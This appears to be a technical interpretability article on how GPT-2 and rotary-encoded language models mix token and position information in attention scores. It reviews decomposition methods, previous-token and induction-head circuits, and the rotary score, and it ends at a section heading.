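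A model can combine word and position through the later-layer counterpart of the token–token term. After the first layer, the vector at each position can hold information that attention heads have copied from its surroundings. In TUPE and DeBERTa, the score that nominally compares only content can then depend on position too. A small mixed term in the first layer therefore doesn't show that the model as a whole keeps word and position separate.

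## What is left of the split after the first layer?

In GPT-2's first layer, a head's input contains only token and position embeddings. From the second layer on, it also includes everything the earlier layers have added to the residual stream. The score still includes the original four comparison terms, but it is now a sum of many more terms.

### Counting the terms

A head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small has four layers before it, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Leaving biases aside, it reads

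2 embeddings + 4 × 12 head outputs + 4 MLP outputs = 54 components

The score is bilinear, so 54 components on each side give 54 × 54 = 2,916 pairwise terms.

| Layer of the head | Components it reads | Pairwise terms | Terms in the original split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 225 | 4 |
| 5 | 54 | 2,916 | 4 |
| 12 | 145 | 21,025 | 4 |

The original four terms probably also get smaller. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) fed GPT-2 a sequence of 512 random tokens and found that the vectors were on average 10.92 times as long after the first layer as at the input, and 109.8 times as long after the last. LayerNorm divides by a number roughly proportional to this length, once for the query and once for the key. If the average held at every position, the four terms would be about 120 times smaller in the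 second layer than in the first, unless the second layer's weights compensated.

Song and Zhong also found that the vectors after the first layer are nearly perpendicular to the input vectors. The first layer could produce this result without erasing the embeddings. If a layer leaves an embedding untouched and adds a perpendicular vector that makes the sum 10.92 times as long as the embedding, the cosine similarity between the embedding and the sum is only 0.09.

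The other 2,912 terms are harder to label, because the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs depend on token and position jointly. For example, a previous-token head copies the token at j − 1 to position j, so the copy contains information about a token that was selected by position. When a later head compares this copy with its query, the resulting term depends on both token and position. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the whole sum, so its output doesn't separate into a token part and a position part either.

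Elhage and colleagues trace the head outputs back further in models without MLPs. If two first-layer heads have attention weights a and b and output matrices W_a and W_b, the term that pairs their outputs in a second-layer score is

sum over k and l of a(i, k) × b(j, l) × x_k^T W_a^T W_QK W_b x_l

Each x is an input vector again, so we could split it into token and position terms. But the attention weights a and b come from a softmax over a particular text, so we can't read this term off the model's weights as we could in the first layer. In GPT-2, the MLPs also block most of these paths.

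Many of the terms may be small. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues compared the matrices directly and found that most heads did not interact substantially across layers. A software bug affected their original diagram, which they later corrected. Even so, each head has thousands of terms, too many to inspect by eye. Gibson leaves extending the position–content product to deeper layers for future work.

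### Averaging over texts and positions

Song and Zhong set aside the question of which component wrote what. They split the hidden state, the vector in the residual stream, by averaging it over many texts:

1. Take C texts of T tokens each. For GPT-2, T is 512 and C is about 6,400.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the hidden state h(c, t) for every text c and position t at the chosen layer.
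3. Average all the hidden states to get the overall mean μ.
4. For each position, average over the texts and subtract μ. This gives the position part, pos(t).
5. For each text, average over its positions and subtract μ. This gives the text part, text(c).
6. Whatever is left is the remainder, rem(c, t).

The result is the mean-based decomposition:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + text(c) + rem(c, t)

It adds up exactly in every layer, because the last step defines the remainder as whatever makes it do so. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state has these values in two short texts:

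| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Text B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Position average | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The overall mean is 3, the position parts are 1, −1 and 0, and the text parts are 1 for A and −1 for B. At position 1 of text A, these add up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the remainder is 1. The remainders are (1, 0, −1) in text A and (−1, 0, 1) in text B.

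Song and Zhong point out that this split has the same form as a two-way analysis of variance, which an agronomist might use to divide crop yields into an overall mean, a fertiliser effect, a soil effect and a remainder. Here the two factors are position and text, and the hidden state takes the place of the yield. If the agronomist plants several plots with the same fertiliser and soil, the differences between those plots show how much of the remainder is noise and how much is a real interaction. A text has only one token at each position, so there are no such repeats. The remainder combines the token at that position, everything the model has computed about it, and any interaction between position and text.

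At GPT-2's input, the position part is almost the same as the centred position embedding from the first-layer split. It differs only to the extent that some tokens are more common at certain positions. The text part contains the text's average token embedding, and the remainder contains each token's difference from that average.

### How large the position part is

Song and Zhong applied the method to several models. The figures below are averages over layers. The rank estimates how many directions of the position parts stand out from noise, and the last column measures the overlap between position parts and text parts.

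| Model | Texts | Rank | Relative norm | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (added position vectors) | OpenWebText | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | WikiText | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| BLOOM (ALiBi) | OpenWebText | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 (rotary) | OpenWebText | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 | WikiText | 8.7 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 | GitHub | 8.7 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

GPT-2's position parts occupy only 11 or 12 of the 768 dimensions, where they trace a smooth curve, often a spiral. In most layers, about half of their total variance lies along a single direction.

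The relative norm divides the strength of the position parts along their strongest direction by the strength of the centred hidden states along *their* strongest direction. GPT-2's value of 84 percent therefore doesn't mean that 84 percent of its hidden state is positional. If position varied along one direction with a variance of 4, and content varied along 100 other directions with a variance of 1 each, the relative norm would be 1, because the strongest direction overall would be the positional one. Position would still account for only 4 of the 104 units of variance.

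The average also doesn't show that the relative norm falls with depth. On OpenWebText, GPT-2's relative norm is 1.00 at the input, 0.97 after eight layers, 0.48 after eleven and 0.08 after the twelfth. No attention head uses the twelfth layer's output, so 0.48 is the lowest value that matters for attention scores. The WikiText figure in the table is doubtful because Song and Zhong's own layer-by-layer values for WikiText average 0.86.

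BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vectors, and the relative norm of their position part is 0.01 to 0.04 at the input. For BLOOM, this is about what sampling noise would produce with 6,400 texts. After one layer, the relative norm on OpenWebText is about 0.14 in BLOOM and 0.15 in Llama 2, so the layers themselves must produce the position part in these models.

All these measurements leave out the first token of each text, because the attention it attracts would distort them. They therefore don't cover the attention sink, one of the strongest effects of position in GPT-2.

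### Expanding the score

With four parts in each hidden state, a score has 16 terms. Half of them drop out. The mean and the text part are the same at every key position in a text, so the softmax removes any term with one of them on the key side. (LayerNorm's divisor makes this only approximately true, as in the first layer.) The other eight terms are:

| Query part | With the key's position part | With the key's remainder |
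|---|---|---|
| Mean | key-only position | key-only content |
| Position part | position–position | position–content |
| Text part | content–position | content–content |
| Remainder | content–position | content–content |

The text part mostly reflects the topic. In GPT-2 on OpenWebText, text parts from the same document have an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for different documents. But the text part can influence a head only through the query. Within a text, any content difference that makes one key score higher than another is in the remainder, which Song and Zhong say they did not study thoroughly.

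For their own expansion, Song and Zhong merge the text part and the remainder into one content vector and leave out the mean. This gives four terms like those of the first layer, with "content" in place of "token". They justify dropping the mean by noting that adding a constant to all scores does not change the softmax. That is right when the mean is on the key side, but when it is on the query side, the term μ^T W_QK pos(j) changes with the key position j. In an appendix, they add the mean back to the position parts because the scores then peak more reliably at the query's own position. This restores the key-only position term, which already favours recent tokens in some first-layer heads.

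In more than 43 percent of GPT-2's 144 heads, the position scores with the mean included were highest at the query's own position for over 80 percent of query positions. This pattern was most common in early layers.

They explain such local attention by the smoothness of the position parts. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7 percent of the squared size of the table of dot products between position parts, and W_QK largely preserves this smoothness. A score that is highest at one position must therefore also be high at the positions around it. This explains why a head favours a neighbourhood, but not how it picks out exactly the previous token, since low-frequency waves have flat peaks.

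Song and Zhong then plotted the four terms separately for selected heads in GPT-2 and BLOOM. They found three typical patterns:

- Where a head attended to neighbouring tokens, the position–position term produced most of the pattern.
- Where a head attended to earlier copies of the current token, the content–content term did.
- Where a head attended to the token after an earlier copy, as induction heads do, it was again the content–content term.

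They conclude that induction heads match token information and do not memorise relative positions. This is convincing for the induction head's own score, because the distance to the earlier copy varies from text to text. But the head depends on an earlier head that copies each token one position forward, so position has its effect before the score is computed, and the mean-based decomposition labels the copied token as content.

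The study covers a few heads. Song and Zhong say that many others look similar, but they don't count them. They also don't remove any term to see whether a head's attention changes.

### What the averages leave out

The copied token is an example of a general problem, which is that the method assigns some signals to content even though they concern position in the ordinary sense. At every position, a previous-token head writes a different token for each text. Averaged over thousands of texts, its output is about the same everywhere, so it hardly affects the position part. The same is true of a signal that counts the tokens since the last line break, provided that line breaks fall in different places in different texts. The position part is therefore only what hidden states at the same absolute position have in common.

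The position parts can also contain information about the texts. If every text in the sample began with a title in capital letters, the first few position parts would contain information about capital letters. To test how much the choice of texts matters, Song and Zhong ran GPT-2 on computer code from GitHub, and the position parts had nearly the same rank and smoothness as on ordinary text. In BLOOM, a similar curve appeared even with random tokens. The relative norm varied more with the choice of texts. After four layers of GPT-2 it was 0.99 on OpenWebText and 0.81 on GitHub, and after eleven layers it was 0.48 and 0.30.

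The low cosine similarity between the position and text parts in GPT-2 doesn't rule out mixed terms, because W_QK can connect any direction on the query side with any direction on the key side. For example, a position part of (1, 0) and a content vector of (0, 1) are at right angles, but if W_QK has a 5 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, the position–content score is 5.

Song and Zhong prove a narrower result, for heads whose W_QK is a sum of four matrices, one for each pairing of position and content, with each matrix built from a few of the corresponding vectors. The exponential of such a head's score is approximately a product of four factors, each with its own matrix. The approximation improves as the position and content vectors get closer to orthogonal. Such a head can set its mixed terms independently of the others, and the theorem does not imply that the mixed terms are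 small.

The weights are better evidence. For each head in a middle layer of GPT-2, Song and Zhong set aside the diagonal of W_QK, rotated the rest so that the main directions of the position parts came first, and deleted all small entries. In many heads, the remaining entries were concentrated in a corner of about 20 × 20, which pairs position directions with each other. Mixed terms would appear in the two strips next to this corner. However, the strips have about 30,000 entries, and many small entries can add up to a large score, so this result makes large mixed terms less likely but doesn't rule them out.

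Mixed terms average to zero over texts, as they do with centred token embeddings in the first layer, so averaging the scores wouldn't reveal them either. Finding them requires looking at individual texts.

The contents of the remainder depend on what one averages over. Adler and colleagues average by token, so their remainder includes the effects of position. They also replaced the attention heads in Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with the heads' average behaviour for each token. Early in training, this didn't change the models' loss on real text. Around the time induction begins, a gap opened between the losses of the original and modified models, and it kept widening. Departures from the average are therefore an important part of what attention does in a fully trained model. Averages by position probably miss at least some of the same computation.

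The remainder also has structure. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the residual stream into orthogonal subspaces that are as independent as possible, without specifying in advance what each should contain. They tested the division in GPT-2 small by changing one piece of information in the input, such as which token came before, and copying over the resulting activations one subspace at a time. They scored how concentrated the effect was from 0 (spread evenly over the subspaces) to 1 (all in one). The average was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random division. So it may be possible to separate "which token came before" from other content in later layers, although position averages can't do it.

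One can also study a head without splitting vectors. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* applies its rearrangement test to Gemma 2, a rotary model, using prompts with 256 pairs of names and favourite colours. The test works in any layer, but it doesn't identify which parts of the hidden state cause the behaviour it describes.

### Position vectors in models that add none

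In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of averaging but also changed the position parts inside running models. They further trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, into several versions, including one with rotary encoding and one with no positional encoding. For each version they averaged hidden states over 32,000 texts. Their "positional vector" is the position part plus the overall mean, and they call the rest "semantic".

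After the first layer, only about the first four tokens have distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors differ at all positions. Dong and colleagues also trained a version without positional encoding in which heads can attend only to the last 512 tokens. The number of positions with distinct vectors grew by 512 with each layer, as if the information spread from the start of the text.

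Without any positional encoding, a head's average output can differ between the first few positions only if the head gives some keys more weight than others. At position 1, the only key available is the one at that position, so the head's average output over many texts is the average value vector. If a head at position i gives all i keys equal weight, its average output is again the average value vector, so the position part is zero everywhere.

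Suppose an attention head scores each key by a coordinate that follows a standard normal distribution over tokens, and copies that coordinate. With more keys, larger values are more likely to appear, and the head gives them more weight. Its average output is 0 at position 1 and about 0.36 at position 2, and it approaches 1 in long texts. Dong and colleagues simulated a head of this kind and saw the same fast rise and levelling off.

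When the weights are equal, the output at position i is an average of i values. If those values are independent, the average has 1/i of the variance of a single value, so outputs vary less from text to text at later positions. This difference in variance carries information about position, but the mean output is the same at every position. A mean-based decomposition therefore can't detect the difference until a nonlinear step, such as an MLP, turns it into a difference in means.

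Dong and colleagues tested which tokens matter for the later positional vectors by deleting parts of the value vectors that attention copies from roughly the first four tokens. The table gives the resulting perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token (lower is better).

| Deleted from the first tokens | TinyLlama, no encoding | TinyLlama, rotary | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B |
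|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.56 | 6.06 | 6.74 | 7.97 |
| Semantic vector | 8.20 | 6.63 | 17.6 | 8.09 |
| Positional vector | over 1,000 | 12.28 | 17.20 | 9.51 |
| Position part only | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 217 |
| Whole value vector | over 1,000 | 11.98 | 16.27 | 9.51 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens act as anchors from which later tokens derive their positions. Results from the model without positional encoding support this well, because deleting the positional vector ruins that model, while deleting the semantic vector does little damage.

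The rotary models are harder to interpret. Deleting only the position part does far more damage than deleting the whole value vector, which contains it. Elhage and colleagues observed that the tokens heads attend to by default tend to have small value vectors, so attending to them changes little. Deleting only the position part leaves the overall mean in place, and heads that attend to the first tokens by default would then copy this mean to every later position. The very high perplexities may therefore come mostly from the remaining mean. In Llama 3, deleting the semantic vector is also as harmful as deleting the positional one.

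To test the effect of positional vectors on the scores directly, Dong and colleagues also removed them from the queries and keys. The high scores of the first tokens dropped sharply in TinyLlama, with either rotary encoding or no position encoding, and in three larger models, Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Yi-9B. The attention sink therefore seems to depend on positional vectors even in models with very different position schemes. The evidence on distance is less consistent. In TinyLlama, scores no longer fell clearly with distance after the removal, even with rotary encoding. For the larger models, they report in the appendix that scores still fell with distance, and describe this as consistent with TinyLlama.

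Their most direct evidence that a model uses these averages comes from editing them. The TinyLlama version without positional encoding was trained on 2,048 tokens, and its perplexity on books rises from 11.92 at that length to over 1,000 at 4,096 tokens. Dong and colleagues took the positional vectors after the fourth layer, stretched the sequence to twice its length by interpolation, and replaced the originals with the stretched vectors at every position except the first four. Without further training, the perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell to 15.58. In a second model they trained from scratch, the same kind of edit lowered it from 110.7 to 29.5. The edit changes the positional vectors for all later heads at once, so it doesn't show which heads rely on them.

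## How do heads in later layers find the previous token?

Most of GPT-2 small's previous-token heads are in the third layer or later, so the vectors they compare already contain the output of earlier layers. Adam Yedidia (2023) found that changing the position embeddings hardly changed the heads' attention. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the heads still rely on W_QK matching each position's embedding to the one before it.

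Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so L4H11 is the twelfth head in the fifth layer. To find previous-token heads, Yedidia averaged each head's attention weights along each diagonal. The previous-token diagonal had the highest average in 69 of the 144 heads. He then divided the second-highest average by the highest, a ratio that is small when a head attends to little besides the previous token. The ratio was 0.33 for L2H2 and L3H3 but 0.01 for L4H11.

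Other studies also found that L4H11 focuses on the previous token. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) used it as an example of such a head, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* gave it the same label based on every feature it examined. Wang, Variengien and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on random tokens in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and found that L4H11 and L2H2 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. Random tokens rarely form words, so familiar word pairs can't explain this result.

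### Averaging the position embeddings

Yedidia divided the position embeddings into groups of 5, 10 or 20 neighbours and replaced each embedding with its group's average. With groups of 10, positions 11 to 20 all have the same embedding. A head that compared these embeddings directly could find the right group, but not the right position within it.

The model's output hardly changed. One prompt gave many examples of repeating a quoted string, then asked GPT-2 to repeat "apple orange" or "orange apple". GPT-2 gave the correct first word a probability of about 99 percent in both cases, although the two words now had the same position embedding. Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

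L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 also kept nearly the same attention patterns. Yedidia judged this from plots of short stretches of text, not an overall measure, but the effect he was looking for would be hard to miss, because a head that couldn't distinguish the positions in a group of ten would spread its attention over the whole group.

He later plotted all 144 heads. At first look, the change mattered little for most of them but was important for L0H4 and L0H7. Gibson found local kernels in both heads, so they need to distinguish nearby positions. Because they are in the first layer, no earlier layer could restore the missing detail.

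### What the causal mask adds

By the third layer, the model has recovered distinctions that its position embeddings no longer contain. Attention heads can recover them because the causal mask lets each position attend to one more key than the position before it. An MLP processes each position separately, so it can't do this on its own.

Suppose one coordinate of the position embedding is simply the position number. After averaging in groups of ten, it is 5.5 at positions 1 to 10 and 15.5 at positions 11 to 20. If a first-layer head attends equally to every visible position and copies this coordinate, its output is the average so far:

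output at position 11 = (10 × 5.5 + 15.5) / 11 ≈ 6.4

The head outputs about 7.2 at position 12 and 7.8 at position 13, so it gives different values to positions that had identical embeddings. Around position 500, its output still rises by about 0.5 per step, as it would with the original embeddings. Only the first ten positions still share the same output, because the average there is always 5.5.

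Yedidia proposes that early heads with broad attention write new position information into the residual stream, where the previous-token heads read it. L1H4 attends fairly evenly and could be one source of this information, but his experiments don't isolate that head.

The mask can also supply position information without the position embeddings. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, an earlier post by Yedidia, explains that GPT-2 prompts usually begin with a special end-of-text marker. A head that attends equally to every token the mask allows gives this marker less weight at later positions. If the head copies something distinctive from the marker, the strength of that signal indicates the current position in the text.

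*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) tested whether later heads use such a signal. Swapping the attention that certain heads gave to the first token affected the model's performance, especially on an acronym's first letter. Slight changes in these heads' attention greatly changed the attention of L8H11, one of the heads that copy the letters. This is independent evidence that position information from the mask reaches later heads, though the study did not look at previous-token heads.

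### Position vectors from a repeated token

To see what position information looks like inside the model, Yedidia fed it a single token, such as "hello", repeated 1,024 times. He recorded the residual stream at every position in a chosen layer and subtracted the average over positions. The token is the same everywhere, so the remaining differences must come from position. Averaging over 100 such prompts, each with a different repeated token, changed the result very little.

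Applied before the first layer, this method gives the position embeddings minus their average. Plotted along their three main directions, these form a helix. The vectors at L2H2's layer also form a helix in nearly the same three-dimensional space, with angles of only 8 to 10 degrees between the two spaces. But the helix is different, so a head set up to read the original embeddings would misread the later vectors.

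Broad attention is probably not the only cause of the change. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* approximates the position signal after the first MLP as

p_i + MLP(p_i)

that is, the position embedding plus what the MLP would output for that embedding alone. The paper compared this with the actual effect of adding position embeddings to real tokens. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first, although the comparison left out LayerNorm and first-layer attention. The MLP therefore rewrites much of the position signal, even though it can't restore the detail lost by averaging.

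The repeated-token method misses position information that depends on differences between tokens, such as the fading signal from an end-of-text marker. Without position embeddings, all the input vectors in a repeated-token prompt would be identical. Each head would then output the same vector at every position, because a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Song and Zhong's averages over real texts can include this information.

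### How L2H2 finds the previous token

L2H2's scores rise with the key's position, much like the key-only position term that Kamoda and colleagues found in the first layer. On the helix, the query points along the curve rather than towards one point on it, which separates neighbouring positions far more strongly than a peak in the scores would. Yedidia suggests this helps because token embeddings and other signals leak into the position directions, and that noise would often hide a small margin.

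A score that rises with position is highest at the latest visible key, which is the current token. L2H2 gives low scores to tokens that match the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous token has the highest score. In a plot of the head's scores before masking, the current token's low scores appear as a dark line along the main diagonal.

A small calculation shows how the two parts combine. Suppose that, after the division by 8, the score falls by 1.1 with each step back, and that a matching token loses 5. For a query far from the start of the text, the weights are:

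| | Current token | One back | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope alone | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Slope and suppression | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| The same, when the previous token is a copy of the current one | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The slope of 1.1 is chosen so that the weight two positions back is a third of the weight one position back, in line with L2H2's ratio of 0.33. The method fails in the last row. If the text contains "very very good", the head at the second "very" also suppresses the first "very" and attends to the word before it. Yedidia saw this kind of failure in real attention patterns when a token appeared twice in a row.

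L2H2's previous-token pattern therefore depends on a token comparison as well as on position. The slope comes from position vectors that earlier layers have rewritten, and a negative score for matching content moves attention from the current token to the previous one. A clean diagonal in an attention plot doesn't show that a position–position term of the embeddings produced it.

### How L4H11 differs

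L4H11's scores have a bright line just below the main diagonal, at the previous token, and no dark line on the diagonal itself. Yedidia argues that a head can easily raise or lower the score of a token that matches the current one, but needs information moved by earlier layers to single out the previous token. He describes L4H11 as an aggregator that combines the outputs of six earlier, less precise heads: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. All six have the dark diagonal.

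The earlier heads may copy the previous token's content to the current position. L4H11 could then use the copy in its query to match a key with the same content. Yedidia doesn't establish whether L4H11 matches copied tokens, copied position information or both, but any of these would produce a bright line at the previous token.

Two of his experiments support the idea that L4H11 relies on earlier heads. In the first, he left the position embeddings unchanged but prevented every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3, which disrupted L4H11's attention pattern.

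In the second experiment, he averaged the position vectors inside the model in groups of ten, using the vectors from the repeated-token method. Averaging them just before L2H2 badly damaged its attention pattern, because no attention layer came between the averaging and L2H2 to recover the detail. The same change just before L4H11 did little damage. L2H2 therefore needs precise position vectors in its input, while L4H11 mostly gets its information in another form.

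The blocking experiment stopped all 48 heads in the first four layers, including the early previous-token heads, from passing information between neighbouring positions. It shows that L4H11 needs some of this information, but not which heads supply it. The result would be the same if L4H11 depended only on tokens copied by L2H2 and L3H3, and not on broad attention.

Yedidia inferred the role of the broad heads from the need for a source of fine position information, and the role of the six particular heads from the score patterns. Blocking only the broad heads, or only one of the six at a time, would test these inferences more selectively. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of his averaging and blocking experiments, though his code is public.

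### A token moved one place

Later heads use what the previous-token heads copy. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the best-known case, a circuit of two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "ninja turtle", and "ninja" appears again later:

1. At "turtle", a previous-token head attends to "ninja" and adds information about it to the residual stream.
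2. At the second "ninja", an induction head forms a query from the current token.
3. The key at "turtle" contains the copied "ninja", so it matches the query and gets a high score.
4. The induction head attends to "turtle" and copies it, which raises the probability that "turtle" comes next.

If the first "ninja" is at position a, the key that matters is at a + 1. Leaving out LayerNorm, the induction head's score there includes the term

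x_i^T W_QK W_prev x_a

where W_prev is the previous-token head's OV matrix. Both x_i and x_a contain the embedding of "ninja", so the term compares a token with a copy of itself. The positions i and a + 1 don't need to enter the comparison at all.

Yedidia tested L4H11's role in this with a prompt that asked GPT-2 to repeat "ninja turtle pirate". After the second "ninja", the model gave "turtle" a probability of 99 percent. He then changed L4H11's attention in the first occurrence of the phrase so that "pirate" received the copy of "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model now gave "pirate" 65 percent and "turtle" 26 percent.

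Without the doubling, the probabilities hardly changed. Yedidia suspects that later layers also read the copies made by earlier previous-token heads, so that changing L4H11 alone is not enough.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. They changed names in a sentence and passed the effect of one head at a time to the keys of GPT-2's induction heads, holding every other head fixed. L4H11 and L2H2 had the largest effects. Since L4H11 was fixed while they tested L2H2, L2H2 must also reach the induction heads directly. The experiment changed the names themselves, so the information these heads pass on includes token content.

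The two-head circuit is a simplification. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested how much of the loss a similar account could explain in a small model. The simplest version explained 35 percent, and a somewhat more general one explained 89 percent. The induction heads in that model also used information from paths other than the previous-token heads and the embeddings.

Some induction heads also prefer recent matches. If a text contains "ninja turtle" and later "ninja pirate", the head may favour "pirate" after the next "ninja". *'Recency bias' in an induction head* found a slight preference for recent matches in a two-layer model without MLPs. The embeddings' position terms don't seem to explain this preference either, since it did not appear to depend on the position embeddings or on any specific head in the first layer.

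### Pointer arithmetic

An induction head can also find "turtle" by computing its position. An earlier head attends from the second "ninja" to the first and copies the first one's position embedding, p_a, to the second. The induction head then attends to the key at the next position, a + 1. Researchers call this pointer arithmetic because the copied position acts as an address, and the head adds one to it.

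With W_dup for the earlier head's OV matrix, the relevant term in the score is

(W_dup p_a)^T W_QK p_j

and it has to be highest at j = a + 1. If the position embeddings are waves, the two matrices can achieve this with a rotation, as a previous-token head could.

| | Moved token | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| What the earlier head copies | the token "ninja" | the position of the first "ninja" |
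| Where it puts the copy | at "turtle" | at the second "ninja" |
| Side of the induction head's score that uses the copy | key | query |
| Comparison | token with token | position with position, shifted by one |

Pointer arithmetic compares two position embeddings, but the query uses the position of an earlier token, which the model found by matching content. Its score is therefore not the position–position term from the first-layer split, which contains p_i, the embedding of the query's own position.

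*Induction heads—illustrated* suggests that pointer arithmetic forms less easily than the circuit with a moved token. Pointer arithmetic requires position information that heads can copy. Heads can't copy the position vectors in Elhage and colleagues' models, because those vectors never enter the residual stream. Such a model could still work out positions itself and copy them, but the walkthrough reports no known evidence that this happens.

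GPT-2 has position embeddings in its residual stream, so pointer arithmetic is possible there. Wang and colleagues looked for earlier heads that affected the induction heads through their queries, as a copied position would have to, and found no significant effect. They tested only one kind of sentence, and other induction heads or texts might give a different result.

### Token and position signals in a circuit

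That study used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in GPT-2 that are mainly responsible for predicting this name. Near the end of the model, "name mover" heads at the last word attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of four earlier heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. These four attend from the last word mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and write information that the name movers use in their queries. Wang and colleagues found that this information contains two signals. A token signal reduces the name movers' attention to the name "John" wherever it occurs, and a position signal reduces their attention to the place where "John" first occurred, whatever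 name is there.

To separate the signals, they ran the model on altered sentences and copied the four heads' outputs into a run on the original sentence. Replacing both names with random ones in the same positions kept the position signal but made the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the first two names kept the token signal and reversed the position signal. Combining such changes gave six conditions.

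The table shows the score for "Mary" as the next word minus the score for "John". Negative numbers mean that "John" has the higher score.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowers the result by 4.4 to 4.9, whichever token signal is present. Reversing the token signal lowers it by about 2. The two effects are nearly additive. Wang and colleagues fit the results with a sum of two terms, 2.31 for the position signal and 0.99 for the token signal. Each term is positive for the original signal, negative for a reversed one, and zero for a random name. The average error is about 7 percent of the original result of 3.55.

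The four heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced it to two groups of earlier heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Altering the position signal in these heads' outputs produced at least 88 percent of the drop caused by altering it in the four later heads. Changing the name while keeping its position produced less than 8 percent of that drop.

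Wang and colleagues left open whether L0H1, one of the duplicate-token heads, finds duplicates by comparing token embeddings. The token–token scores that Kamoda and colleagues later computed for it suggest that it does. A token comparison therefore finds the earlier "John", and the model passes on that token's position for later heads to copy.

How the model encodes that position is less clear. Wang and colleagues took the four heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moved all the names further along but kept the distance between the two "John"s the same. The result was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before, so the signal doesn't depend on absolute position. They expect it mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences. But a longer opening also leaves the order of the names unchanged, so the signal could instead mark whether "John" was the first or second name.

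The signal with the larger effect on which name the name movers attend to is about position. Someone looking at an attention plot would probably conclude that these heads select keys by content, because they attend to the right name wherever it appears. The mean-based decomposition would also hide the role of position, because it would count most of the copied signal as content.

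## Can the split be made in models with rotary position encoding?

A model with rotary encoding adds no position vector to its token embeddings, so multiplying out the score doesn't give a separate position–position term. Instead, the model rotates the query and key, and the effect of the rotation depends on what the two vectors contain. Several substitutes for the split exist, but each relies on an assumption that the split in GPT-2's first layer doesn't need.

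*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use rotary position encoding.

Some models leave part of each query and key unrotated. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a head in Pythia-1B, an open research model, that rotates only 64 of its 256 coordinates. Multi-head latent attention, used in DeepSeek-V3, has an unrotated path for content and a separate rotated path for position.

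### The rotary score

Rotary encoding groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs. Each pair defines a plane with its own frequency ω. In that plane, the model rotates a query at position i by the angle ωi and a key at position j by ωj. It doesn't rotate the value vectors.

In one plane, let the query's part have length a and angle α before rotation, and the key's part length b and angle β. After rotation, the angles are α + ωi and β + ωj. A dot product is the product of the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so summing over planes f gives

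score(i, j) = sum over f of a_f b_f cos(ω_f (i − j) + α_f − β_f)

With sinusoidal position embeddings, the position–position term is a similar sum of waves, but the head's weights fix the height and offset of each wave. In a rotary head, both depend on the content of the two vectors.

*Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) uses an equivalent form. With d = i − j for the distance, each plane contributes

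A cos(ωd) + B sin(ωd)

where A is the dot product of the two unrotated parts and B is q_1 k_2 − q_2 k_1. Content determines A and B, and distance determines the cosine and sine, but every term is a product of the two.

The rotary score cannot be written as a content term plus a distance term. If it could, moving a key from one position behind the query to two would change the score by the same amount for every query. But a query of zero gives the same score at every distance, so that amount would have to be zero. The same holds for any other move, so the distance term would have to be constant. *LLM Biases* (2026) also concludes that the exact score entangles distance with content, and uses an approximation to isolate a positional factor.

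In terms of the QK circuit, the score is

x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K x_j

where R_(j−i) performs the rotation for that offset in every plane. The head has a different bilinear form for each distance. In the first layer, where x contains only a token embedding, one can still compute every score from the weights, but it takes a separate token–token table for each distance. With GPT-2's vocabulary and context length, that would be about 2.6 trillion entries, a thousand times as many as in the four tables of the original split.

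### A fast plane and a slow plane

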